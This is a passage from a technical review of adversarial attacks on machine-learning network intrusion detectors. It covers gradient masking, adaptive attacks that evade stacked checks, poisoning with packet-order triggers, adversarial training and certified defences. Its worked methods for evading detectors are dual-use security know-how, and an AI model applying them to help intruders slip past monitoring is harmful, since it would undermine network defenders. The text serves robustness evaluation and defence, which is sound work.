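This could affect the shape of the curves. Raj and colleagues describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of a feature's range, but they standardised the features, so it is a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the recording were spread evenly over one day, ε = 0.01 would move the timestamp by about four minutes and ε = 0.1 by about 42. A network that had memorised the time of a half-hour attack could therefore look robust at ε = 0.01 and fail at ε = 0.1. Retraining without the timestamp and flow identifier would show how much the result depends on them.

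Raj and colleagues also report what they call a CLEVER score. The real CLEVER method estimates the smallest change that would make a particular model misclassify an input. Their version takes 100 samples from a class and averages the distances between them:

score = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

The formula doesn't include the model, so the "CNN", the LSTM and the random forest would all get the same score. The score is also a poor measure of how easily an attacker can evade detection. Two malicious flows could be 10 units apart, giving a score of 10, even if each were only 0.1 from being classified as benign. The study's advice about which classes are naturally hard to attack therefore has little support where it relies on this score.

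The results for some classes are based on very few flows. Of the 246,283 flows in the test set, one is ARP spoofing and 142 are UDP floods. In most of the results, mistaking one attack for another also counts as an error.

The study does show that two networks with clean accuracy above 99% lost most of that accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1. This is useful evidence against choosing a detector by its clean accuracy. It is weaker evidence about real intruders. Raj and colleagues describe the changes as ones an attacker could plausibly make, but they later acknowledge that the attacks would produce broken packets.

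### Two verdicts on random forests

The random forest in the same study had the highest clean accuracy, 99.98%, but its accuracy fell to 26.8% under FGSM at ε = 0.01. Ibraheem and colleagues concluded the opposite, that random forests resist FGSM and PGD better than neural networks do.

Their evidence is thin because the accuracies they compare, 99.80% for the random forest and 81% for a feedforward network, are results on the ordinary test set, although in one passage they describe the 81% as accuracy under attack. They give no separate accuracy under attack for either model, and don't explain how they ran two gradient attacks on the random forest, which has no gradient.

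Both studies base their arguments on the fact that a decision tree compares each feature with a threshold, so a small change has no effect unless it moves a feature across one. Ibraheem and colleagues expect most changes to leave features on the same side, while Raj and colleagues expect most to move them across. Either can happen, depending on how close the flows are to the thresholds. Zaro's exact search found that tree-based models can resist nearly every permitted change at some budgets.

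The collapse that Raj and colleagues report also needs checking. They used the "CNN" to generate the altered flows and then passed them to the forest, whose accuracy stayed between 26.6% and 28.0% at every budget. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so the forest may have been labelling almost everything benign. A very effective attack could cause this, but so could a mistake such as giving the forest features on a different scale from its training data. Running the same code with ε = 0 would distinguish the two, because the forest's accuracy should return to 99.98% if there is no such mistake.

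### Gradient masking

A recurrent network can win a comparison because the attack couldn't find a useful gradient. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are no use for finding adversarial examples, although those examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three causes:

- Operations with no slope, or rounding errors, can make the gradient missing or wrong.
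- Randomness in the network or its input can change the gradient from one calculation to the next.
- Very deep calculations can make the gradient too small or too large to use.

The third cause matters most for recurrent networks, whose gradients can vanish over long sequences. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same effect in defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output.

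An LSTM's gates can also mask gradients even when the sequence is short. Each gate applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). If a gate's input is z = 40x and x = 0.5, then z = 20, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(z) to exactly 1. The calculated slope is then zero, so FGSM and PGD do not change x, even though lowering it to 0 would halve the gate's output.

A tester can get around this by calculating the gradient on a softened copy of the network. If the copy divides z by 10, the gate's input is 2 and the sigmoid's slope is about 0.1, which is large enough for the tester to work out which way to move x. The tester then runs the altered flow through the original detector, because only that detector's output counts.

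*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) shows the same problem in feedforward networks whose training had pushed their units into flat regions. More than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. FGSM failed at first but was highly successful with a more stable estimate of the gradient. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* completely defeated six published defences that relied on masking and partly defeated a seventh.

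### Checking for masking

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) sets out three checks that a tester can run on any architecture.

| Check | Why it should hold |
|---|---|
| Iterated attacks do at least as well as one-step attacks at the same ε | Small steps can follow changes in the gradient |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box attacks | An attacker who knows the model can also use every black-box method |
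| Every flow evades detection if ε is unlimited | The attacker could replace its features with those of a benign flow |

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that an attack's success rate should rise with the number of steps and the size of the budget. The test with an unlimited budget should run without traffic rules, because they can make some flows impossible to disguise at any budget.

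The bidirectional GRU that Arqane and Boutkhoum tested failed the first check. Its accuracy was 54.89% under FGSM but 63.15% under PGD, although both had the same budget and PGD took enough steps to use all of it. PGD hid more malicious flows than FGSM did, so the failure was on benign flows. The study's figures imply that FGSM caused false alarms on about 46% of benign flows and PGD on about 8%. PGD should have been able to find the changes that FGSM found, so something was wrong with the attack or the gradients. Testers should run the checks separately on malicious and benign flows, because they could miss a failure like this if they looked only at accuracy or only at recall.

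Failing a check doesn't prove that the architecture is to blame. When Abou Khamis and Matrawy tested an LSTM on UNSW-NB15, BIM and PGD did no more damage than FGSM, while DeepFool did much more. The loss may have had misleading gradients, especially as the study lists a sigmoid activation for the LSTM layers. But DeepFool had no fixed budget, so it may have done more damage by making larger changes. Gradient masking is also a concern for non-recurrent networks, since Zaro's CNN failed the second check when a black-box search beat PGD.

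In the study by Raj and colleagues, PGD beat FGSM at every budget on both neural networks, so the first check shows no sign of masking. They didn't run black-box attacks on those networks or attacks with an unlimited budget, so the other two checks weren't done.

Passing all three still doesn't rule out gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that some networks seem to learn to mask their gradients without any obvious design feature causing it, and that a tester can't be sure until someone finds the right attack. It proposes several measures to make masking easier to assess. At least one attack in any comparison should therefore work without gradients, such as HopSkipJump or a search that changes one feature at a time. If that attack reverses the ranking, the original ranking reflected how well the gradient attacks worked on each network.

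## Why changing the architecture does not remove the weakness

Even a fair comparison ranks only the networks it includes, so it can't rule out that another architecture would avoid the weakness. The main explanations of why adversarial inputs exist make that unlikely, because they depend very little on whether a network is feedforward, convolutional or recurrent. However, each explanation rests on assumptions that a traffic detector doesn't always meet.

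### Many small changes add up

FGSM works on a linear detector because small changes add up when they all push the score the same way. With 78 flow features, weights of size 0.1 and a change of ε = 0.05 to each feature, the score shifts by 78 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.39. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by √78 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.044.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks share the weakness of linear models because designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. A ReLU unit is linear whenever it is on, LSTMs also behave fairly linearly, and designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly on the straight part of the curve. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, FGSM produced an error rate of 99.9% in a classifier with no hidden layers and 89.4% in a network of maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions.

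A large shift in the score doesn't always change the classification. A drop of 0.39 is enough to hide a flow that scores 0.3 above the threshold, but not one that scores 0.5 above it. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can set each feature separately, which is rarely possible with real traffic.

### More inputs, more room to attack

If the weights stay the same size, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. But designers usually give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, so that its output stays about the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the argument for this. With d inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√d, so the aligned shift is

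ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

For an untrained linear detector with standardised, independent inputs, the scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1. The table shows the results at ε = 0.05, assuming a threshold of zero and normally distributed scores.

| Inputs | Weight size | Random shift | Aligned shift | Verdicts an aligned change can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.113 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 34% |
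| 784 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 5.00 | Nearly all |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the result to deep networks. They measured the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, because FGSM raises the loss by roughly ε times that sum. At the start of training, the sum grows with √d in any stack of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU units. The layout makes almost no difference because the starting weights compensate for it. A unit with four times as many inputs starts with weights half the size.

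The proof needs several conditions:

- Every weight starts with a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and those within a unit are uncorrelated.
- ReLU switches off half of the units, whatever their weights.
- Every input has a similar set of paths to the output.

Residual networks fall outside the proof because their shortcuts break the first condition. Average pooling also breaks it and makes the gradients smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues don't cover recurrent networks. These networks reuse the same weights at every step, so their layers are not independent when unrolled.

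Training changes the weights, so the proof no longer holds for a trained network. To test whether the pattern still holds, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, enlarged the images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a CNN on each size. The larger images contained no new information and accuracy stayed the same, but the slopes still grew with √d, and the networks became easier to fool.

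Training also affected robustness, so two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot in how easily they are fooled. Adversarial training weakened the link between vulnerability and input size and eventually broke it, though by then accuracy had started to fall. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could add a little accuracy, but it made a network much easier to fool.

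Flow records contain redundancy similar to that of the copied pixels, since the mean, maximum and total of the packet lengths all describe the same packets. Adding another such column gives a feature-space attack one more value to change, but a real attacker gains no new freedom. A real attacker therefore controls fewer independent values than there are columns.

### Different networks learn the same fragile features

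The linear argument explains why one network is weak but not why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation based on the training data. They call any number computed from the input a feature f, and let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

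and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose the standardised mean gap between packets averages 0.3 in malicious flows and −0.3 in benign ones. This feature helps distinguish the two, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.5 can lower the malicious average to −0.2, close to the benign value. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using the feature, because the loss depends only on how well the features predict the labels.

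Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it as that class, so the new labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

| How they chose the new class | Accuracy on unaltered images |
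|---|---|
| No change (ordinary training) | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule based on the old class | 43.7% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The 43.7% is the more striking result because the visible content of each training image consistently pointed to the wrong class. The network could only have learned from the small alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

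They then trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, a widely used residual CNN. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. We would expect this if attacks transfer because the networks rely on the same fragile features.

The same reasoning applies to traffic. In the slow DoS attack, the attacker could send a fragment every five seconds instead of every ten. The mean gap in the row that a feedforward network reads would fall from 8.2 to 4.5 seconds. A CNN reading a grid of packets and a recurrent network reading one step at a time would both receive five-second gaps. If all three networks had learned to identify this attack by its long gaps, the change would mislead them all. Rearranging the layers could not recover the ten-second gaps, because the traffic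 would no longer contain them.

The giveaway features in UNSW-NB15 are a real example, since changing them fooled every model that Flood and colleagues tried.

Ilyas and colleagues worked only with images, and they don't claim that fragile features cause every adversarial input. They cite perturbations deliberately built not to transfer, from which a new network could learn almost nothing. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the most widely shared features aren't the most fragile. In its experiments, attacks on a slightly hardened image classifier transferred to other architectures better than attacks on an ordinary one. A tester who relies on a surrogate should therefore also try a slightly hardened one.

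### Networks with random weights

If a network is easy to fool before training starts, a flaw in training can't be the cause. Several theorems show that this is true of many networks. They fix an input x, draw the weights at random, and prove that a change of length about

‖x‖ / √d

will very probably flip the sign of the output. With standardised inputs, ‖x‖ is about √d, so the change has a length of about 1 however many inputs there are.

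Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that most fully connected ReLU networks are vulnerable if their layers narrow quickly. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find adversarial examples in random two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) covered deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions.

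Proofs for convolutional networks are more recent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist but gave no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gave a method for finding them, but under stricter conditions.

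| Source | Type of random network | Condition on layer widths | What finds the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers | For smooth activations, less than exponential in the number of inputs | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | No exponential gap between layers | One gradient step |
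| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Almost none | No method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations but not ReLU | Little or no growth from layer to layer | One gradient step |

All five hold the number of layers fixed while the number of inputs grows. This condition matters because Bartlett and colleagues also show that a random ReLU network with enough layers gives nearly the same output for every input, so an attacker can't change its decision and it can't be used for detection.

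Most of these proofs show that the network is almost linear near x. Daniely and Mehalel's version has three parts. Suppose, for example, that the score at x is at most 1, that its gradient there has a length of at least 0.5, and that the gradient changes by at most a third of that length within a distance of 4. The slope then stays at or above about 0.33 over a 4-unit move downhill, so the move lowers the score by at least 1.33 and changes its sign.

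Whether a change of 4 units is small depends on how many values the input has. A standardised input with 10,000 values has a length of about 100, so the change is 4% of that length. A flow record with 78 features has a length of about 8.8, so the same change is 45% of its length.

Daniely's formula leads to the same conclusion. It applies to networks with odd activation functions, such as tanh, for which σ(−z) = −σ(z). If the first layer is fully connected, the change needed is at most

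τ / √(d − 2)

times the length of the input, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). A probability of 90% requires τ to be about 9.8. With 10,000 inputs, this limits the change to about a tenth of the input's length. With 78, the limit is 1.12 times the input's length, and setting every feature to zero would be a smaller change than that. A much smaller evasive change may well exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a detector of this size.

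The theorems also don't cover training, and Bartlett and colleagues don't know whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to work. Some experimental evidence suggests that the weakness remains. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using MNIST images scaled to a length of 28. For most images, they found an adversarial change only a few units long.

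Recurrent networks don't fit these proofs either, because they reuse their weights and effectively gain a layer with every packet. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* instead treats the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the network's state, and gives separate guarantees about when adversarial inputs exist and how large a change a network can withstand.

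Another set of theorems traces the weakness to the data. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, most of them lie close to a boundary of any classifier that divides them into a few large classes. This would make every architecture vulnerable, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images aren't spread out like that. Network traffic isn't either, because attack tools send the same few packets repeatedly, so many flows are nearly identical.

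### Why poisoning works across architectures

Poisoning changes the data a network learns from, whereas evasion exploits what the network learned from clean data. Training adjusts the weights to fit the examples and cannot distinguish false examples from true ones. A network that can represent both the real pattern and the attacker's fits the poisoned data best by learning both. A more capable architecture can represent more patterns, including more false ones.

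Suppose the attacker's trigger is the order of the packets, with a long packet third and a short one fourth instead of the other way round. Both orders have the same mean, minimum, maximum and total length, so a feedforward network that reads only these statistics can't distinguish them. If ten poisoned flows labelled "benign" match a thousand malicious flows on every statistic, the network has to give all 1,010 the same score. The score that best fits the labels is a 99% probability of an attack, so the backdoor fails. A recurrent network that reads the packets in order can distinguish the ten poisoned flows and learn the trigger.

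In this example the simpler network is safer only because of its inputs. An attacker who knew this would choose a trigger that shows up in the statistics, as Bachl and colleagues did when they changed a packet's time-to-live.

The relabelled images that Ilyas and colleagues used are indirect evidence for the same point. Different architectures learned patterns that the researchers had attached to the wrong labels, though some learned them better than others. The experiment didn't test poisoning, however, because the patterns predicted the class in ordinary images, whereas a backdoor trigger usually predicts nothing outside the poisoned examples.

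### The case for architecture

Some networks are less vulnerable than others. Goodfellow and colleagues found that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, were significantly less vulnerable than ordinary networks. Such networks are far from linear, which Goodfellow and colleagues think makes them harder to train. They also point out that a network with a large enough hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can represent functions that resist small changes to the input, but ordinary training isn't designed to find those functions.

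Low-dimensional data may also help. Flow records already have few features, and elShehaby and Matrawy suggest using even fewer as a defence. The √d rule partly supports this suggestion, since going from 784 inputs to 78 at the same ε makes the shift about 3.2 times smaller.

But attackers don't have to use the same ε. Researchers usually keep ε small for images so that people won't notice the change, whereas disguised traffic mainly has to keep working, so the attacker can often make larger changes. A detector with 78 inputs at ε = 0.16 undergoes the same shift as one with 784 inputs at ε = 0.05. Zaro considered changes of up to 0.2 feasible, though on features scaled with logarithms.

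The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation either. The five networks in elShehaby and Matrawy's depth experiment had the same number of inputs but very different recall under attack, and the two-unit detector was easy to evade even though it had only two inputs.

Architecture also influences which features a network learns, because its inductive bias makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A CNN with max pooling easily learns a pattern that can appear anywhere in a flow, while a recurrent network can learn that one event has to follow another. Two detectors trained on the same traffic may therefore rely on different fragile features, and an attack designed for one may fail against the other.

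Changing the training method can also reduce how well attacks transfer, even if the architecture stays the same. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares two copies of the same CNN, one trained on labels and the other by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match different versions of the same image. Attacks designed for one copy had little effect on the other. This limits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, because it suggests that fragile features are useful only for a particular way of learning. Poor transfer makes a surrogate attack harder, but it does not protect against an attacker who can query the detector or obtain its weights.

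An architecture helps most when it lets the detector read something that the attacker can't change without giving up the attack. A slow DoS attack, for example, works only if its requests never finish. A flow record doesn't show this, but a neural network that follows the connection's contents could learn to detect it if they aren't encrypted. Even then, the network may rely on the gaps between packets instead if they predict the label well enough in the training data.

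### Less vulnerable is not immune

A fair test can support the claim that one detector is harder to evade than another, but no detector is secure simply because it is an LSTM or a CNN. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the detector's weights, its inputs and the changes available to the attacker, all of which can differ between two detectors with the same architecture.

These results don't show that every detector can be evaded, because the theorems cover random networks with many inputs and the experiments on fragile features cover images. Limits on what an attacker can change can also rule out evasion, as they did when padding could only raise the two-unit detector's score. Some networks have a proven limit on how far a change to the input can move the score, but the proof depends on the particular weights or on restrictions the designer placed on them. A vendor who claims immunity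 should be able to produce such a proof for the trained detector and for changes that a real attacker could make.

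## Hardening a detector and checking that it holds

The usual way to make a detector harder to evade is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered flows with their correct labels. This can help even without proof that the detector is immune.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

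As before, θ stands for the weights, J for the loss and S for the changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is an evasion attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of training flows and run PGD on each one against the current weights.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered flows.
3. Attack the next batch from scratch, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

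Every PGD step needs its own gradient calculation, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. A developer can save time by altering the flows once and reusing them, but the network then learns to resist attacks computed for an older version of itself.

Adversarial training can also lower recall on unaltered attacks. In the earlier example, an attacker could shift the mean gap between packets far enough to make malicious flows look almost benign. Training against such changes teaches the network to ignore the gap, so it misses any attack that only the gap would have revealed.

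In 2021, Debicha and colleagues adversarially trained their feedforward detector on data containing 30% to 90% PGD examples, then attacked it with PGD again. Larger training budgets helped up to a point, but a strong enough attack still lowered accuracy considerably. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell slightly. A larger share of PGD examples helped only when the training budget was 0.7. Since they trained and tested with the same attack, their results don't show how the detector would handle a different one.

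### Attacks that were missing from training

In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a hardened detector against several attacks. They retrained ACID, a neural network that classifies traffic by clustering, on flows with added random noise. This method is related to adversarial training but takes less computation. The table shows how often altered password-guessing flows evaded the retrained detector. The universal perturbations come from the method of Nasr and colleagues.

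| Training | Random changes | PGD | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal noise on every feature | 11.3% | 48.4% | 100% |
| Noise fitted to each feature | 20.2% | 40.1% | 84.8% |

The fitted noise stopped about 60% of PGD evasions, but universal perturbations still succeeded 85% of the time, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the protection. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because the attacks could change each feature by up to a fifth of its range and the flows were the faulty FTP password-guessing traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

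Recent studies report similar results. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, trained groups of six models on PGD examples and found them 0.6 percentage points less accurate than groups trained without them. The training helped least against attacks that inject features or reshape traffic statistics instead of following a gradient. Alatawi reviews earlier studies and finds mixed results; in one study, adversarial training did little even against FGSM. Ennaji and colleagues criticise several published systems for depending on known attack patterns and for the resources retraining requires.

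*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) usefully proposes training a detector on examples from one attack method and testing it on examples from another. It uses FGSM and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce altered flows. But three of its four classifiers had a higher F1 score on the FGSM flows than on unmodified traffic. For k-nearest neighbours, the score rose from 77.05 to 83.58. Either the FGSM changes had little effect or the two test sets contained different mixes of flows. A tester should first confirm that each attack defeats an unhardened detector.

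Other developers train on traffic altered in ways that protocol rules allow, so that the network doesn't learn to resist impossible flows. Li and Zhang (2026) report that this approach gave 97.4% accuracy on unaltered traffic from household and industrial devices and 90.6% on traffic altered at ε = 0.10.

Even models that resist evasion well can miss new attacks. The random forest and boosted trees that Zaro tested each detected 99.7% of altered flows at ε = 0.2. When an attack family was missing from training, the random forest detected on average 76.2% of its unaltered flows, and the boosted trees detected 40.2%. Robustness can also decline as traffic changes. The CNN's recall under its worst attack fell from 90.9% to 80.3% when Zaro tested it on later traffic.

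### Attacking the whole defence

An adaptive attack targets the detector together with everything added to protect it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed the need for such attacks in 2018. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

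Suppose an operator protects the two-unit detector with a second check that flags any flow with b below 0.68. FGSM at ε = 0.05 moves the flow from (0.5, 0.7) to (0.45, 0.65), which fools the network but fails the check. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore suggest that the defence works. An attacker who knows about the check lowers b only to 0.68 and still lowers a by 0.05. The score is then −0.01, so the flow passes both tests within the original budget.

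To find such changes automatically, a tester can minimise the worse of the two results:

max( s₁(x + δ) − t₁, s₂(x + δ) − t₂ )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and t₁ and t₂ their alarm thresholds. The flow evades both when the maximum falls below zero. Other defences call for other changes to the attack:

| Defence | What an informed attacker tries |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Other attacks, larger budgets, and features left out of training |
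| Random noise in the input | Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies |
| Rounding or another step with no slope | Calculating gradients on a smooth copy, then testing on the original |
| Blocking repeated queries | Preparing the attack on a surrogate |
| A certificate for small changes | Changes outside the certified limits |

Olukola and Rahimi ran an adaptive test on their defence, which combines six models with signals of disagreement, uncertainty and abnormality. Two attacks designed with full knowledge of it succeeded only 4.2% of the time and left accuracy at 94.4%. However, accuracy on clean and ordinarily attacked data combined was only 84.8%. If the figures are comparable, the adaptive attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones, which suggests they were weak, since an informed attacker could have reused the ordinary attacks. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that testing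 against two attacks doesn't provide a guarantee. They also set the threshold for flagging suspicious inputs at a false positive rate of 10%, which few operators could tolerate.

### Architectures with a built-in limit

No number of failed attacks proves that a better one doesn't exist. The best case for architecture comes from designs that limit how far any attack can move the score. A network f has a Lipschitz constant L if, for every input x and every change δ,

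|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

If the detector's score has Lipschitz constant L and a malicious flow scores m above the threshold, no change to the input shorter than m/L can bring the score below the threshold. For example, if m = 0.3 and L = 2, no change shorter than 0.15 can evade detection.

A designer can bound L by multiplying together the maximum factors by which the layers can stretch a change. In the two-unit detector, the first layer stretches changes by √5, ReLU never stretches them, and adding the two units stretches them by at most √2. The product is √10, or about 3.16. The flow that scores 0.1 therefore has a guaranteed radius of 0.032, exactly the distance at which DeepFool reached the boundary.

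The bound is rarely so tight in a large network, because the layers don't all stretch the same change by their maximum amount. The product then overestimates L, and the guaranteed radius becomes too small to be useful. Designers can avoid this by restricting the weights during training. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, for example, keeps the stretch of every layer to at most 1.

A low L can't be interpreted without the margins, because dividing every score by ten divides both L and the margin by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. The radius also measures the total length of the change across all features, so if an attacker changes 42 features equally, a radius of 0.15 covers only 0.023 per feature.

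Recurrent networks can have such limits too. In the ten-packet example, the slopes add up to 2.23, so a flow with a margin of 0.3 can't evade detection if every packet changes by less than about 0.13. With the forgetting factor of 0.8, this limit stays near 0.12 even for long flows. With a factor of 1.1, the first of 100 packets would have a slope of more than 6,000, so the guarantee would cover only tiny changes.

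The restriction reduces accuracy when benign and malicious flows lie close together. If two such flows are 0.1 apart and L = 2, their scores differ by at most 0.2, so they can't both have a margin above 0.1.

A monotone network offers a different guarantee, that raising certain features never lowers the score. This helps against attackers who can only add things, such as padding. The two-unit detector isn't monotone in a. A flow at a = 0, b = 0.78 scores 0.06, but raising a to 0.1 lowers the score to −0.04, because the first unit is off and the second has a weight of −1 on a. Changing that weight to zero removes this weakness for every flow. A designer can make a network monotone in a feature by using activations that never decrease and allowing no negative weights on any path from that feature to the score.

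This constraint prevents the network from treating a small value of that feature as a sign of attack. If malicious packets are unusually short, a detector that is monotone in packet length can't learn this. The guarantee also covers only features that the attacker can't lower, so totals suit this design better than averages. For example, adding a thirteenth packet to the slow DoS flow raises the packet count but lowers the mean gap, so a network that is monotone in both could still miss the attack.

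### Certifying a detector with random noise

Randomized smoothing can give almost any detector a guarantee. The system classifies many copies of a flow, each with different random noise, and returns the commonest verdict. A small change to the flow shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading verdict has a probability of at least p, which must exceed one half, no change shorter than

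R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

The system can only estimate p, so it uses a cautious lower bound and gives no verdict if that bound is one half or less. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses 200 copies per flow and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 200 agree, the bound on p is only 0.966, and the largest provable radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.46. With 10,000 copies it would be 0.80. The certificate applies to the smoothed system, so the operator has to classify all the copies of each flow in live use.

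Adding the same amount of noise to every feature works better for pixels than for network traffic, where one feature may tolerate large changes and another almost none. BARS therefore fits the noise to each feature and to the shape of the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues compared its mean certified radius with that of ordinary smoothing on ACID and on CADE, the method for detecting unfamiliar attacks.

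| Detector and traffic | Equal noise | BARS |
|---|---|---|
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.511 |
| ACID, DDoS | 0.141 | 0.186 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.151 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.0043 | 0.018 |
| CADE, DoS | 0.0035 | 0.013 |

These radii are averages over all features, but an attacker would look for the feature with the smallest radius. For the DDoS flows, the average is 0.186, but the radius is 0.094 for the longest gap between forward packets and 0.052 for the initial window size. The radius for each feature is smaller when several change at once.

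Wang and colleagues also show that a detector's design can greatly affect its robustness. They varied the number of autoencoders in Kitsune while holding its F1 score at about 0.98. The mean radius was 4.55 with two autoencoders, 0.46 with 32 and 2.58 with 64, so it did not consistently rise or fall as autoencoders were added. Their plots label Kitsune's radii as results for benign traffic. If that applies here too, the radii measure how hard it is to cause a false alarm, not to hide an attack.

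Li adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly. The detectors are large language models that read flow features as text, so the results don't transfer directly to the three network types, but they show how much it matters to train with noise. Without it, the models had certified accuracy of 14% to 33% in three of four tests and 57% in the fourth. Training with noise raised this to between 68% and 100% on two datasets. On a third dataset, it stayed at or below 24% until Li added more noisy copies. The choice of features mattered less, since random sets did nearly as well when training and certification used the same ones.

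At a budget of 0.05 per feature, Li certified 55% to 100% of flows on the two easier datasets. However, the certificate for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 covers only 14 features and leaves out timing, which a slow DoS attacker would change. It does cover TCP flags, but switching one flag is a change of 1, and the largest median radius was 0.96. At least half of the flows therefore have no guarantee against a single switched flag.

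### Sequences and inserted packets

BARS can't certify detectors that read sequences. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) explains that ordinary certificates treat each input separately and don't directly apply to models that use past inputs. Liu and colleagues, for example, altered some flows to hide later ones. A certificate for the last flow alone would remain valid because that flow was unchanged, but the detector's verdict on it could still flip.

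Inserted packets cause another problem because they shift every packet that follows. If a flow has packet lengths of 60, 1,500, 60 and 1,500 bytes, adding a 60-byte packet at the start changes the lengths in the second, third and fourth positions by 1,440 bytes each, far outside any useful radius. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend smoothing to cover inserted packets along with padding and delays. They tested it on two datasets and six models that read flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes, and report much stronger guarantees than BARS with little loss of performance on clean traffic.

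Yan and colleagues also pair the certified model with an anomaly detector. The guarantee covers small changes, while large ones make the traffic look abnormal. An evaluator should check for changes that are too large for the guarantee but too small to trigger the anomaly detector.

### Guarantees against poisoning

Monotonicity, smoothing and limits on the score all take the trained weights as given. If a detector has learned from poisoned data to classify flows with a certain trigger as benign, a certificate may show that this wrong classification is robust by a wide margin.

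Poisoning attacks require a separate guarantee. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, applies randomized smoothing to the training labels. The method trains many classifiers, each on labels with random flips, and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the more labels an attacker would have to flip to change the result. The guarantee does not cover flows that an attacker alters after training.

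### What image benchmarks suggest for traffic

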